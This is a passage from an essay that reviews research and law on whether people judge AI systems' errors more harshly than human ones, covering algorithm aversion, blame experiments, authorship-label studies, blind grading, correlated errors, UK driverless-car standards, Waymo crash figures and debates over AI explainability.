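| Forecaster | Rated by people who saw no results | Rated by people who saw only this forecaster's results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 3.04 | 2.49 |
| The participants themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 |

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in a machine more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake. The table also fits a milder explanation, that people expected more of the model to begin with and, after seeing its errors, trusted it about as much as they trusted themselves. They still trusted it too little, because its errors were smaller than their own. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

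The mistakes were not really the same, because the model and the human forecaster missed by different amounts. In most of the studies, the human forecaster was the participant, who may have disliked being replaced. The last study used a stranger's forecasts, and people still became less willing to use the model after seeing its results.

### When people prefer the machine

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite preference, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. According to the summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a person. This result conflicts with algorithm aversion less than it appears to, because Dietvorst's participants also trusted the model more than people until they saw its results.

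Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article was written by a person and how much by GPT-2, an early language model. The students relied more on advice from ChatGPT than from other students. They also relied more on linguists than on other students, so they may simply have favored advisers they thought were more expert.

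MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, covering over 82,000 reactions to 93 kinds of decision. People preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need for it to treat them as individuals. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud but not for therapy or job interviews.

In a later analysis, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21). The d value is the difference between the average responses to AI and to the alternative, divided by the standard deviation of responses. At −0.21, a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no preference.

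Effects vary widely around the average. The effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −1.20 to 0.78, and if effects follow a bell curve, about a third of settings would favour AI. Zehnle and colleagues think that resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds that people sometimes underuse a good system and sometimes rely too much on a bad one.

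Much of this research measures whether people would rather have a person or a machine do a job. Someone can prefer a human doctor and still judge a wrong diagnosis the same way whether a doctor or a machine made it.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

People usually see only a few of a machine's answers and have to guess what the others would be like. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw whether it had answered a different question correctly, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that researchers use to test language models, on subjects from chemistry and law to logic puzzles.

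For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, probably wouldn't change anyone's view of the model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds. For random pairs, the small model predicted an average chance of revision of 46 per cent after a wrong answer and 32 per cent after a right one.

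These guesses matter because people use a model where they expect it to succeed. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. The second is more capable, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may trust it with all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

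The more a mistake costs, the surer a user should be that the model is right before using it. If a right answer is worth £1 and a wrong one costs £99, the model is worth using only if it is more than 99 per cent likely to be right. The next table shows how well people's expectations matched the performance of two models at different thresholds, where a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| How sure the user must be | Alpaca, a small model | GPT-4 |
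|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of eight models at the lowest threshold and the worst at the highest. It answered more questions correctly, but its successes led people to expect too much. The differences at high thresholds are small. The researchers also calculated all these scores from a program's predictions of people's beliefs, not from the beliefs of people who had used each model.

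A smaller experiment comes closer to comparing people with machines. Participants saw answers to chemistry questions and logic puzzles, knowing that each came from either a person or an AI system but not which. They predicted further answers more accurately when the answers came from people. Because they didn't know the source, prejudice against machines can't explain the difference. They seem to have drawn conclusions from both kinds of answers in the same way, and this worked better for answers from people.

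### Human difficulty as a guide to machines

People judge an error partly by how hard they find the question themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, measured how often adults wrongly answered each of 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent for people, and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard.

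The researchers then paid 911 people for accurately predicting ChatGPT's answers and 222 others for accurately predicting a random person's. Neither group knew about the other. When the share of people who failed a question rose by ten percentage points, the predicted chance of success fell by about seven points for a person and three for ChatGPT. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after a hard one, as they did with a person.

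They therefore judged the machine by a weaker version of the rule they used for people, not a harsher one, and this misled them because the rule didn't fit the machine. In one sense they gave ChatGPT the fair play Turing asked for, but judging evidence fairly also requires asking what a given mistake shows about the particular person or machine that made it.

Making a machine seem human can make the problem worse. In another experiment, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI system would answer questions from two sets. People did better on one set and the system on the other. When the system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 per cent of participants ended up giving it both sets, compared with 15 per cent when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

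Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions but sometimes misunderstands what they ask. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have given the first. The researchers showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real errors that other parents had rated equally useless. Of those who saw the more humanlike errors, 49 per cent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw the less humanlike ones.

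Most of Dewey's answers were good, so these parents underrated it. But their caution was understandable, since they hadn't seen its overall record, and an answer about baby food is a fair reason to wonder whether it had understood the question.

Other studies have found the same habit. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026), He, Shorrer and Xia asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose for a user in decisions about risk, patience and generosity. The average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that GPT-4o would choose as they had, about as strongly as they did when predicting another person's choice.

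The most recent test comparing mistakes on easy and hard tasks gave a different result. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting to draw ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents.

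The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the true difference might be as large as the effect of two extra mistakes, so this result doesn't show that people ignore difficulty. Mistakes on easy diagrams also lowered people's stated expectations of AI somewhat more than mistakes on hard ones did.

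Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine having weaknesses that humans don't have, as long as they can tell what those weaknesses are. People rely on calculators without expecting them to hold a conversation. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is odd but easy to predict, whereas parents had no such pattern to go by in Dewey's errors.

### Blame for the same harm

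People can lose confidence in a performer without blaming it, because blame also depends on what they think the performer intended and could have done. César Hidalgo and his colleagues studied this in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), using dozens of paired scenarios. In each pair, a person or a machine took the same action with the same result, and each participant read only one version.

In one scenario, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half of them for certain or try to save everyone, with a 50 per cent chance of success. Both options save 5,000 people on average. When the attempt to save everyone failed and the whole town died, participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician.

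Hidalgo concludes that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A politician who takes a risk and fails at least meant to save everyone, but readers may not think an algorithm has intentions at all. This tendency can favour the machine when the intention is bad. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in 2022 that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated against women in hiring than when a person did, largely because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible.

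Blaming only bad intentions, which machines lack, would explain the hiring result but not the tsunami result. Under that rule, people would have no reason to blame the algorithm more than the politician. Participants may have been judging whether an algorithm should risk a town's safety at all. If so, they were holding it to a different standard, or answering a different question.

In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues examined how people divide blame when a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver controls the car and the other can intervene, and either may be a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was the person or the machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. The researchers feared that juries might therefore be too lenient with faulty automated cars.

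A year later, Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers for comparable mistakes, even in situations that might be harder for the car. Their participants judged one driver at a time, whereas Awad's participants judged cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine, so they could also blame the person. This may explain the opposite results, though the scenarios differed in other ways too.

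A general bias against machines cannot explain all these results, because people blamed the machine less than the person when both drivers erred, were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, and followed the same advice more readily when it came from an algorithm. People may still be biased against machines in particular settings, and one study found such a bias even when the machine had the harder job.

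### The same work under another name

Researchers can also give people a finished piece of work and change only what they are told about its author. In 2024, Brian Porter and Édouard Machery did this with poems by well-known poets and poems that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in those poets' styles. They told some readers that a person had written the poems, told others that AI had, and told the rest nothing. Readers gave lower ratings when they believed the author was AI. Yet they rated ChatGPT's poems higher than the poets' own, perhaps because ChatGPT's were simpler and the readers were not experts.

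The label and the writing thus had opposite effects. The invented ratings below, out of ten, show how an ordinary comparison could miss both.

| | Labelled as human | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poem by a person | 7 | 6 |
| Poem by AI | 8 | 7 |

Readers prefer the AI poem by one point but take a point off for the AI label. A researcher who labels every poem correctly sees only two scores of 7, and may conclude that readers find the poems equally good and don't care who wrote them. Testing all four combinations of poem and label reveals both effects.

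*The human-authorship halo* (2025) labelled passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and GPT-4's versions of them as human or AI writing, sometimes falsely. Readers were more likely to prefer a passage labelled "human", whoever had written it. When language models judged the passages, they showed the same preference more than twice as strongly. Loyalty to one's own kind therefore probably does not fully explain the preference, although the models may have learnt it from people's writing.

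Knowing that a seller is a machine can also affect whether people buy. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2019 study in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional salesperson, but purchases fell when it disclosed that it was a machine. Customers may prefer a human seller for reasons other than the quality of the sales talk, such as wanting a person to complain to later.

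Labelling advice as AI-generated does not always make people rate it lower. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises an analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only had to evaluate what an adviser had written. So someone might rate a diet plan from AI as highly as one from a dietitian but follow only the dietitian's.

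### Blind grading of professional work

Hiding who produced a piece of work lets experts compare the work itself. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Experienced professionals supplied typical tasks from their jobs, such as writing a legal brief or a care plan, with a finished example of each. Other professionals in the same occupation compared that example with a model's version without being told which was which.

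Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the first round, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and it has released stronger models since. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50 per cent. If one comparison in ten were a tie, it would score 55 per cent.

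GDPval shows that experts often prefer a machine's work when they don't know whose it is. It doesn't measure prejudice, because no group graded the same work knowing who had produced it. Nor does it show how people would react to a serious mistake, because a care plan that could kill the patient counts as one lost comparison, the same as a badly organised one. Graders may also have guessed from the style which work was a machine's, as careful readers sometimes can.

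Experts can rate AI work highly even when its source is fairly obvious. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They rated 60.0 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2 per cent of those by each paper's best human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

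The AI systems presented each criticism in a fixed format with quotations as evidence, while the human criticisms came from ordinary prose, so the scientists could probably tell them apart. Any prejudice they had against AI wasn't enough to cancel GPT-5.2's lead. The format may also have helped the AI systems, since human reviewers had not been asked to quote evidence for every point.

### What hiding the author can reveal

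Suppose 100 officials read the AI system's flood-defence summary with the research assistant named as its author, and another 100 read the same summary with the AI system named as its author. The second group gives it a lower average mark, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Someone who calls this prejudice relies on the following argument.

1. Officials give the same summary a lower mark when they believe that a machine wrote it.
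2. Only the name differed, so their belief about the author lowered the mark.
3. Who wrote the summary has no bearing on what the mark is supposed to measure.
4. So the lower mark is a result of prejudice.

The experiment establishes the first two premises but cannot establish the third, which depends on the question the officials were answering. If they had to say whether a cited article exists, it doesn't matter who supplied the citation once they have looked it up. If they had to say how far to trust 30 references they had no time to check, it is reasonable to consider who supplied them. Authorship can also matter when the mark is for the author's achievement, as with a thesis.

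Experimenters can check some of these reasons with the convergence test, for example by telling both groups that a librarian has verified every reference. They could also give a third group the same summary and attribute it to a temporary worker who has invented sources before. If officials mark the worker's summary as low as the machine's, they are probably reacting to a poor record and not to the author being a machine. If the machine's mark stays lower after both changes, and the officials were asked only about the summary's quality, prejudice becomes a much better explanation.

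Blind marking keeps prejudice about the author out of the mark, but to judge whether the author was careless, an official has to know what the author could have checked.

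## When a different standard for machines is justified

An official who has marked the two flood-defence summaries blind may still decide to check the AI system's future work more strictly than the human assistant's. Whether this is unfair depends on the official's reason. The usual starting point is that like cases deserve like treatment, so a person and a machine that do the same task equally well should have to meet the same standard.

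Anyone who wants to hold machines to a different standard has to name a difference that matters to the standard's purpose. One check is to imagine a person with the same feature. For example, an official might judge an AI system's summaries more strictly because they go to a thousand offices. If the official would be just as strict with a person whose summaries went to a thousand offices, the reason is the number of readers, not that the author is a machine.

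A standard also differs from the test used to check whether someone meets it. A blind student may take an exam in Braille but still need the same pass mark as everyone else. Many reasons for treating machines differently justify testing them differently, but not holding them to a different standard.

### One mistake, a thousand patients

Suppose two cities each have 1,000 patients with the same condition. In one, each patient sees a different doctor, and each doctor independently has a 1% chance of choosing the wrong treatment. In the other, one AI model treats all 1,000. There is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden fault that makes it choose the wrong treatment every time. Otherwise, it always chooses the right one.

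With n patients and an error rate of p, the expected number of errors is np, which is 10 in both cities. For the doctors, the variance is np(1 − p) = 9.9. The model makes either no errors or 1,000, so its variance is n<sup>2</sup>p(1 − p) = 9,900. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance.

| | Independent doctors | One model |
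|---|---|---|
| Expected errors | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of no errors | 1 in 23,000 | 99% |
| Chance of 30 or more errors | less than 1 in a million | 1% |

Each patient has a 1% risk of error in either city, so a patient who cares only about being treated correctly has no reason to prefer the doctors. If the harm from each error doesn't depend on how many others occur, the expected harm is also the same in both cities. The example therefore doesn't show that the model is a worse doctor.

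The spread of errors matters when total harm isn't proportional to the number of errors. The two cities have the same expected number of errors, but suppose each city's hospital can rescue up to 50 wrongly treated patients. The first city's hospital will almost certainly rescue all of them. In the second city, there is a 1% chance that 950 patients will go without rescue, so the expected number of unrescued patients is 9.5.

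Shared errors can also be easier to notice. If the patients arrive one after another, and staff see that the first 100 are all getting worse in the same way, they can switch the model off. The expected number of errors is then 1, compared with 10 for the doctors, whose scattered mistakes may never form a pattern. A hospital that relies on one model should therefore introduce it gradually and watch for clusters of similar failures.

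Doctors' errors are not fully independent, because doctors learn from the same textbooks. For decades, many advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increased the risk of cot death. A model, in turn, may fail with only some patients. If each of n patients has a probability p of being affected by an error, and the errors for any two patients have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the number of errors is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With 1,000 patients and a 1% error rate, even a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10.

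Shared errors are a good reason to be careful about giving all the work to one person or model, but not to judge a particular diagnosis more harshly. The same danger would arise if every doctor followed one specialist's guidelines. The argument would no longer apply if hospitals used several models whose errors were unrelated, though models trained on similar data may make related errors.

### Scale and improvement

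Even a system whose errors are unrelated to one another may do far more work than any person. A £100,000 test adds 10p to the cost of each summary if the system writes a million of them, but £1,000 if an assistant writes 100. It therefore makes sense to test the system more thoroughly, but not necessarily to demand a lower error rate. Ten thousand assistants writing 100 summaries each would produce just as many false references at the same rate. Rejecting a system that is better than people also does harm on a large scale. The argument for more thorough testing wouldn't apply to a system that worked for only one office.

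Machines can also improve in a way that people can't, because a developer can send one correction to every car in a fleet, while a driver learns from her own mistakes. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that respondents to a British call for evidence listed fleet-wide correction among the behaviours found only in automated vehicles.

The prospect that a machine will improve may be a reason for leniency. Hospitals tolerate trainee surgeons' mistakes partly because the trainees will get better. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the people injured by the early cars are not necessarily those who benefit later.

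A developer that knows about a fault and can correct it in every copy of a system has less excuse for the next accident, which is a reason to be strict about repeated mistakes. An update can also introduce new faults, so a good record for last year's software is only partial evidence about this year's. Neither argument applies to a system that nobody can update.

### The "careful and competent" driver

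Britain is setting a legal standard for driverless cars, which were Estrada's example of a possible double standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. In its draft of June 2026, the Department for Transport set the minimum at the level of those drivers.

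The standard for self-driving vehicles is almost the same as the one British law already applies to people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. But many people sometimes fall below this standard. The average driver is sometimes tired or distracted, and the average includes people who are drunk. Someone who passes a driving test of about 40 minutes can drive badly for years if the police don't notice. A machine has to meet the standard before it can drive itself, so enforcement is stricter for machines even though the standard is almost the same.

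The law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland had considered two alternatives: driverless cars could be required to be as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through his own fault, or only to be safer overall than the average driver. All respondents wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

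Some critics consider the standard of a careful and competent driver too low for machines that never get tired. The Department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay the safety benefits. A higher standard could also be unfair, since the law doesn't require a racing driver to drive more safely than a careful and competent driver on public roads, even if her reflexes are much better than other people's.

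The Department also rejected a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials will be too small to show whether a fleet has met it. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. A fleet would have to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was lower than that. In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport writer Wolmar (2026) says London has a couple of dozen test cars. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would take about 500 years to cover that distance.

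The draft therefore relies on behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and driving predictably. A short test of behaviour works for people because anyone who can handle a roundabout also knows many things the examiner doesn't ask about, but a machine that can handle one may lack that knowledge.

Driving examiners can assume that a learner knows not to drive on with somebody trapped under the car, but they can't assume this of a machine. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Examiners therefore have good reason to test machines on situations that they would never set for a learner. They could drop some of these extra tests if the machines' weaknesses became as familiar and stable as people's.

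### What Waymo's figures compare

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury. The table gives the main kinds of injury crash.

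| Kind of injury crash | Expected with average drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

These are a company's figures about its own cars, but other researchers can check them against public crash reports. The method also appears in a peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025).

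The average driver is the wrong comparison for the British standard, because the Department's draft requires data on drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Still, careful drivers would need about 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's taxis. That seems a lot, especially since other people cause some of the crashes that careful drivers are in.

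The comparison leaves out motorways, and the five areas get little snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars use only city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Staff can advise a car remotely when it meets something unusual, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the software. Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because the cars have not driven far enough. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, one would expect only three or four deaths over that distance.

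In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that American results will carry over to London's complex roads. This doubt is a good reason to collect evidence in London, but it doesn't undermine the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people where they already drive.

### Average safety and tolerable kinds of error

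A fleet of self-driving cars can have fewer crashes than human drivers overall and still make some errors that nobody should accept. Waymo likewise doesn't treat its crash figures as proof that its cars are "safe enough". It decides that through a separate process before it releases new software.

The mix of crashes also differs. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with average drivers. The figures don't show who ran into whom, so many of these may be human drivers hitting a Waymo taxi from behind.

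Some odd failures injure nobody. Wolmar overtook a self-driving test car that was stuck in a one-way street in London because it could not tell whether a parking car was in its way. Most learner drivers could handle this. Injury counts would miss such a failure, but a stationary car may block an ambulance, so a regulator needs to set limits on obstruction as well as on crashes.

Other failures may put one group at greater risk. In March 2024 the minister Anthony Browne accepted that automated vehicles probably could not distinguish blind or partially sighted pedestrians from others, according to Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2024). Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, including 2 blind pedestrians, and driverless cars would kill 50, including 10 blind pedestrians. Switching to driverless cars would halve total deaths but increase deaths among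 blind pedestrians fivefold.

The Department's draft would count this against the cars, because one of its aims is to avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. This is a fair limit on kinds of error rather than a special burden on machines, because the same objection would apply to a new method of teaching people to drive if it had the same effect.

The strangeness of a machine's error is, on its own, a weaker reason for a stricter standard. A person killed by a texting driver is no better off than one killed by a self-driving car's software error that any human driver would have avoided. A strange error can still be important evidence, because it may be a sign of other weaknesses that nobody has tested for. That concern should fade as self-driving cars accumulate a long record in varied conditions.

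People may condemn the cars after an ordinary crash too. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo car collided with a motorbike on the Old Kent Road in London while trying to turn right out of a queue of traffic. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...*, writes that many people took a photograph of the scene as conclusive proof that such cars are dangerous. Human drivers often collide with motorbikes when turning across traffic, and one crash is very little evidence of how often the cars crash.

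### Who answers for a driverless car

Human drivers who cause harm can lose their licence, their money or their freedom, which gives them a reason to be careful. These penalties cannot deter a self-driving car. If nobody has to answer for what the car does, a regulator has good reason to demand more proof of safety in advance.

The Automated Vehicles Act deals with much of this problem by making organisations responsible. The law firm Ashfords explains that drivers will not be held responsible while the car is in self-driving mode. An authorised company must instead ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test. If the car can make a whole journey without a person in charge, a separate operator has to keep it roadworthy and respond to breakdowns, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

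The system is not yet complete, and the government expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies used the older rules for private hire cars, which leave the driver legally responsible even while the software is driving. A permit scheme for driverless services had opened in May, but no operator had completed its first stage in London.

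Responsibility also extends to the people who maintain the cars. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the draft principles set no competence requirements for technicians who repair and recalibrate automated vehicles. The complaint seems fair, because a badly adjusted sensor could make a car drive dangerously even if its software is good.

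If no one answers for a machine's mistakes, that is a reason to hold it to a stricter standard. The reason no longer applies once the law names someone who can compensate the victim and correct the fault, even if the technology stays the same. Some victims may still want a wrongdoer who can feel remorse, which a company can't, but that doesn't help a regulator decide how safe the machine should be. Public blame is also a poor guide, since in experiments people blame machines more than people in some settings and less in others.

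### Abbott's legal neutrality

The law professor Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) for *AI legal neutrality*, the principle that the law should not discriminate between people and AI when they do the same task. He objects to unequal rules because they can lead businesses to choose the worse performer, not because he claims that machines have rights. An American employer pays payroll tax on a cashier's wages but not on a self-service till, so the till may be cheaper even if the cashier does the job better.

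Holding machines to a stricter liability rule than people can lead to more injuries. Suppose a taxi firm's human drivers injure ten people a year, and the firm has to pay only for the five cases in which courts find the drivers careless. Driverless cars would injure only six people a year, but the firm would have to pay for all six. If each injury costs the same, the firm saves money by keeping its human drivers, even though they injure four more people a year.

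Abbott would have courts judge a machine that does a person's job under negligence law, where liability depends on whether someone took reasonable care. Once machines are clearly safer than people, he would also judge people by the machines' standard. Many drivers would then have to pay for accidents that no human could have avoided. English law already takes a similar approach to learners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one when deciding whether she had to compensate her injured instructor. Courts can make drivers pay compensation without blaming them, but sending drivers to prison by this standard would be much harder to defend.

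Abbott's argument for equal rules is strong, but it doesn't show that negligence is the right rule. If the taxi firm had to pay for every injury, whether a person or a machine was driving, it would pay for ten with human drivers and six with machines, so it would choose the machines. One reason to prefer this rule is that a victim can ask a driver what happened, but may find it very hard to prove what went wrong in a car's software.

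### Do machines owe better explanations?

A decision is *opaque* when people can't readily find out how the decision-maker reached it. Many people want AI systems to be less opaque, particularly when the systems help decide who gets a loan or a job. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan object that this demand may hold machines to an unrealistic standard. The philosopher Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly as follows.

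1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So the demand is a mistake.

The support for premise 1 is that people often don't know why they made a decision. They act on a hunch and find reasons afterwards. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more explanation from algorithms than from people because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

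Zerilli and colleagues base premise 2 on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs and aims. If a bank clerk refuses a loan, the applicant wants to hear that her income is too low for the repayments, not how the clerk's neurons fired. Zerilli and colleagues argue that a machine should give her the same kind of explanation, and that she doesn't need a description of its internal workings.

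An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, supports a similar view of decisions by public bodies. If the human standard of explanation stays in place, the agency remains fully responsible for a decision, however it was made, and people can question the decision in ordinary language. This is a good argument about what to tell the person affected, but it doesn't settle what an engineer or a regulator needs to know.

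The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. They argue that when a technical detail makes an artefact malfunction, people need an explanation of its design to understand the failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, software pushed the nose down because it treated the aircraft as close to stalling, and two crashes killed 346 people. That explains what the software did, but to prevent another crash, engineers also had to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which could be faulty.

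Zerilli and colleagues could reply that people get the same treatment when something goes wrong physically. If a pilot suddenly behaves strangely, doctors may scan his brain instead of asking for his reasons. The rule would then be to examine the inner workings of any person or machine that malfunctions. This reply seems right, but machines would still face more inspection if their faults more often lie in their design. That part of the argument would apply even to very reliable systems, because they too would need investigating when they failed.

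Hill accepts premise 1 for the sake of argument and rejects premise 2. He argues that people's hidden processes are fairly predictable and much the same from one person to the next, whereas those of AI systems change quickly and differ from system to system. His extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. A more ordinary worry is that an AI system may find new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them. If Hill is right, even machines that are as transparent as people need to be more transparent, because what remains hidden in them is more dangerous.

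The risk of hidden discrimination is a better argument for learning more about a system than for making it give reasons. A system could discriminate in a new way and still offer a plausible justification, just as a person can. A regulator who fears this might learn more by comparing the system's decisions about thousands of similar applicants. The Department for Transport also treats explainability separately, and left it out of its draft principles for driverless cars because it thinks other rules can deal with it better.

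Hill says his reason depends on what present AI systems are like. It might no longer hold if there were only one kind of opaque AI, if it changed as slowly as people do, and if long observation had made it as predictable as they are. It would also apply to people if new kinds of human appeared who were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems. Because he applies the same test of stability, uniformity and safety to people and AI systems, Hill denies that he is defending a double standard.

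Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that a different standard may be justified because people have a right to privacy and machines don't. The ministry can't read the research assistant's diary to find out why she invented a source, but it can inspect every record the AI system keeps. This difference would remain even if technology improved, but it would disappear if machines acquired a right to privacy.

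## Whether the concepts used in evaluation have a gap

Suppose the ministry has read all of its AI system's records and knows how the invented source got into the summary. Two officials who know the same facts may still disagree about whether the system was careless. If the existing rules for using the word "careless" give no answer, or give conflicting answers, the officials have found a *concept gap*.

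### Open texture

In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that people never fully define most of their words for things in the world. Suppose a man says there is a cat next door, then goes in, sees it, strokes it and hears it purr. Then it grows to a gigantic size, or dies and comes back to life. He could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or an animal of a new species. According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann thought people would hesitate over what to say in such cases.

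Waismann called this feature of words *open texture*. As Shapiro and Roberts (2019) roughly define it in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be a thing for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the thing determine whether the word applies.

Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but a club for tall men can settle the matter by admitting any man who is at least 1.835 metres tall. Nobody can remove a word's open texture this way, because nobody can foresee every case that will raise a doubt. Waismann's example is gold. A chemist could define it very exactly and still not know what to call a substance that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

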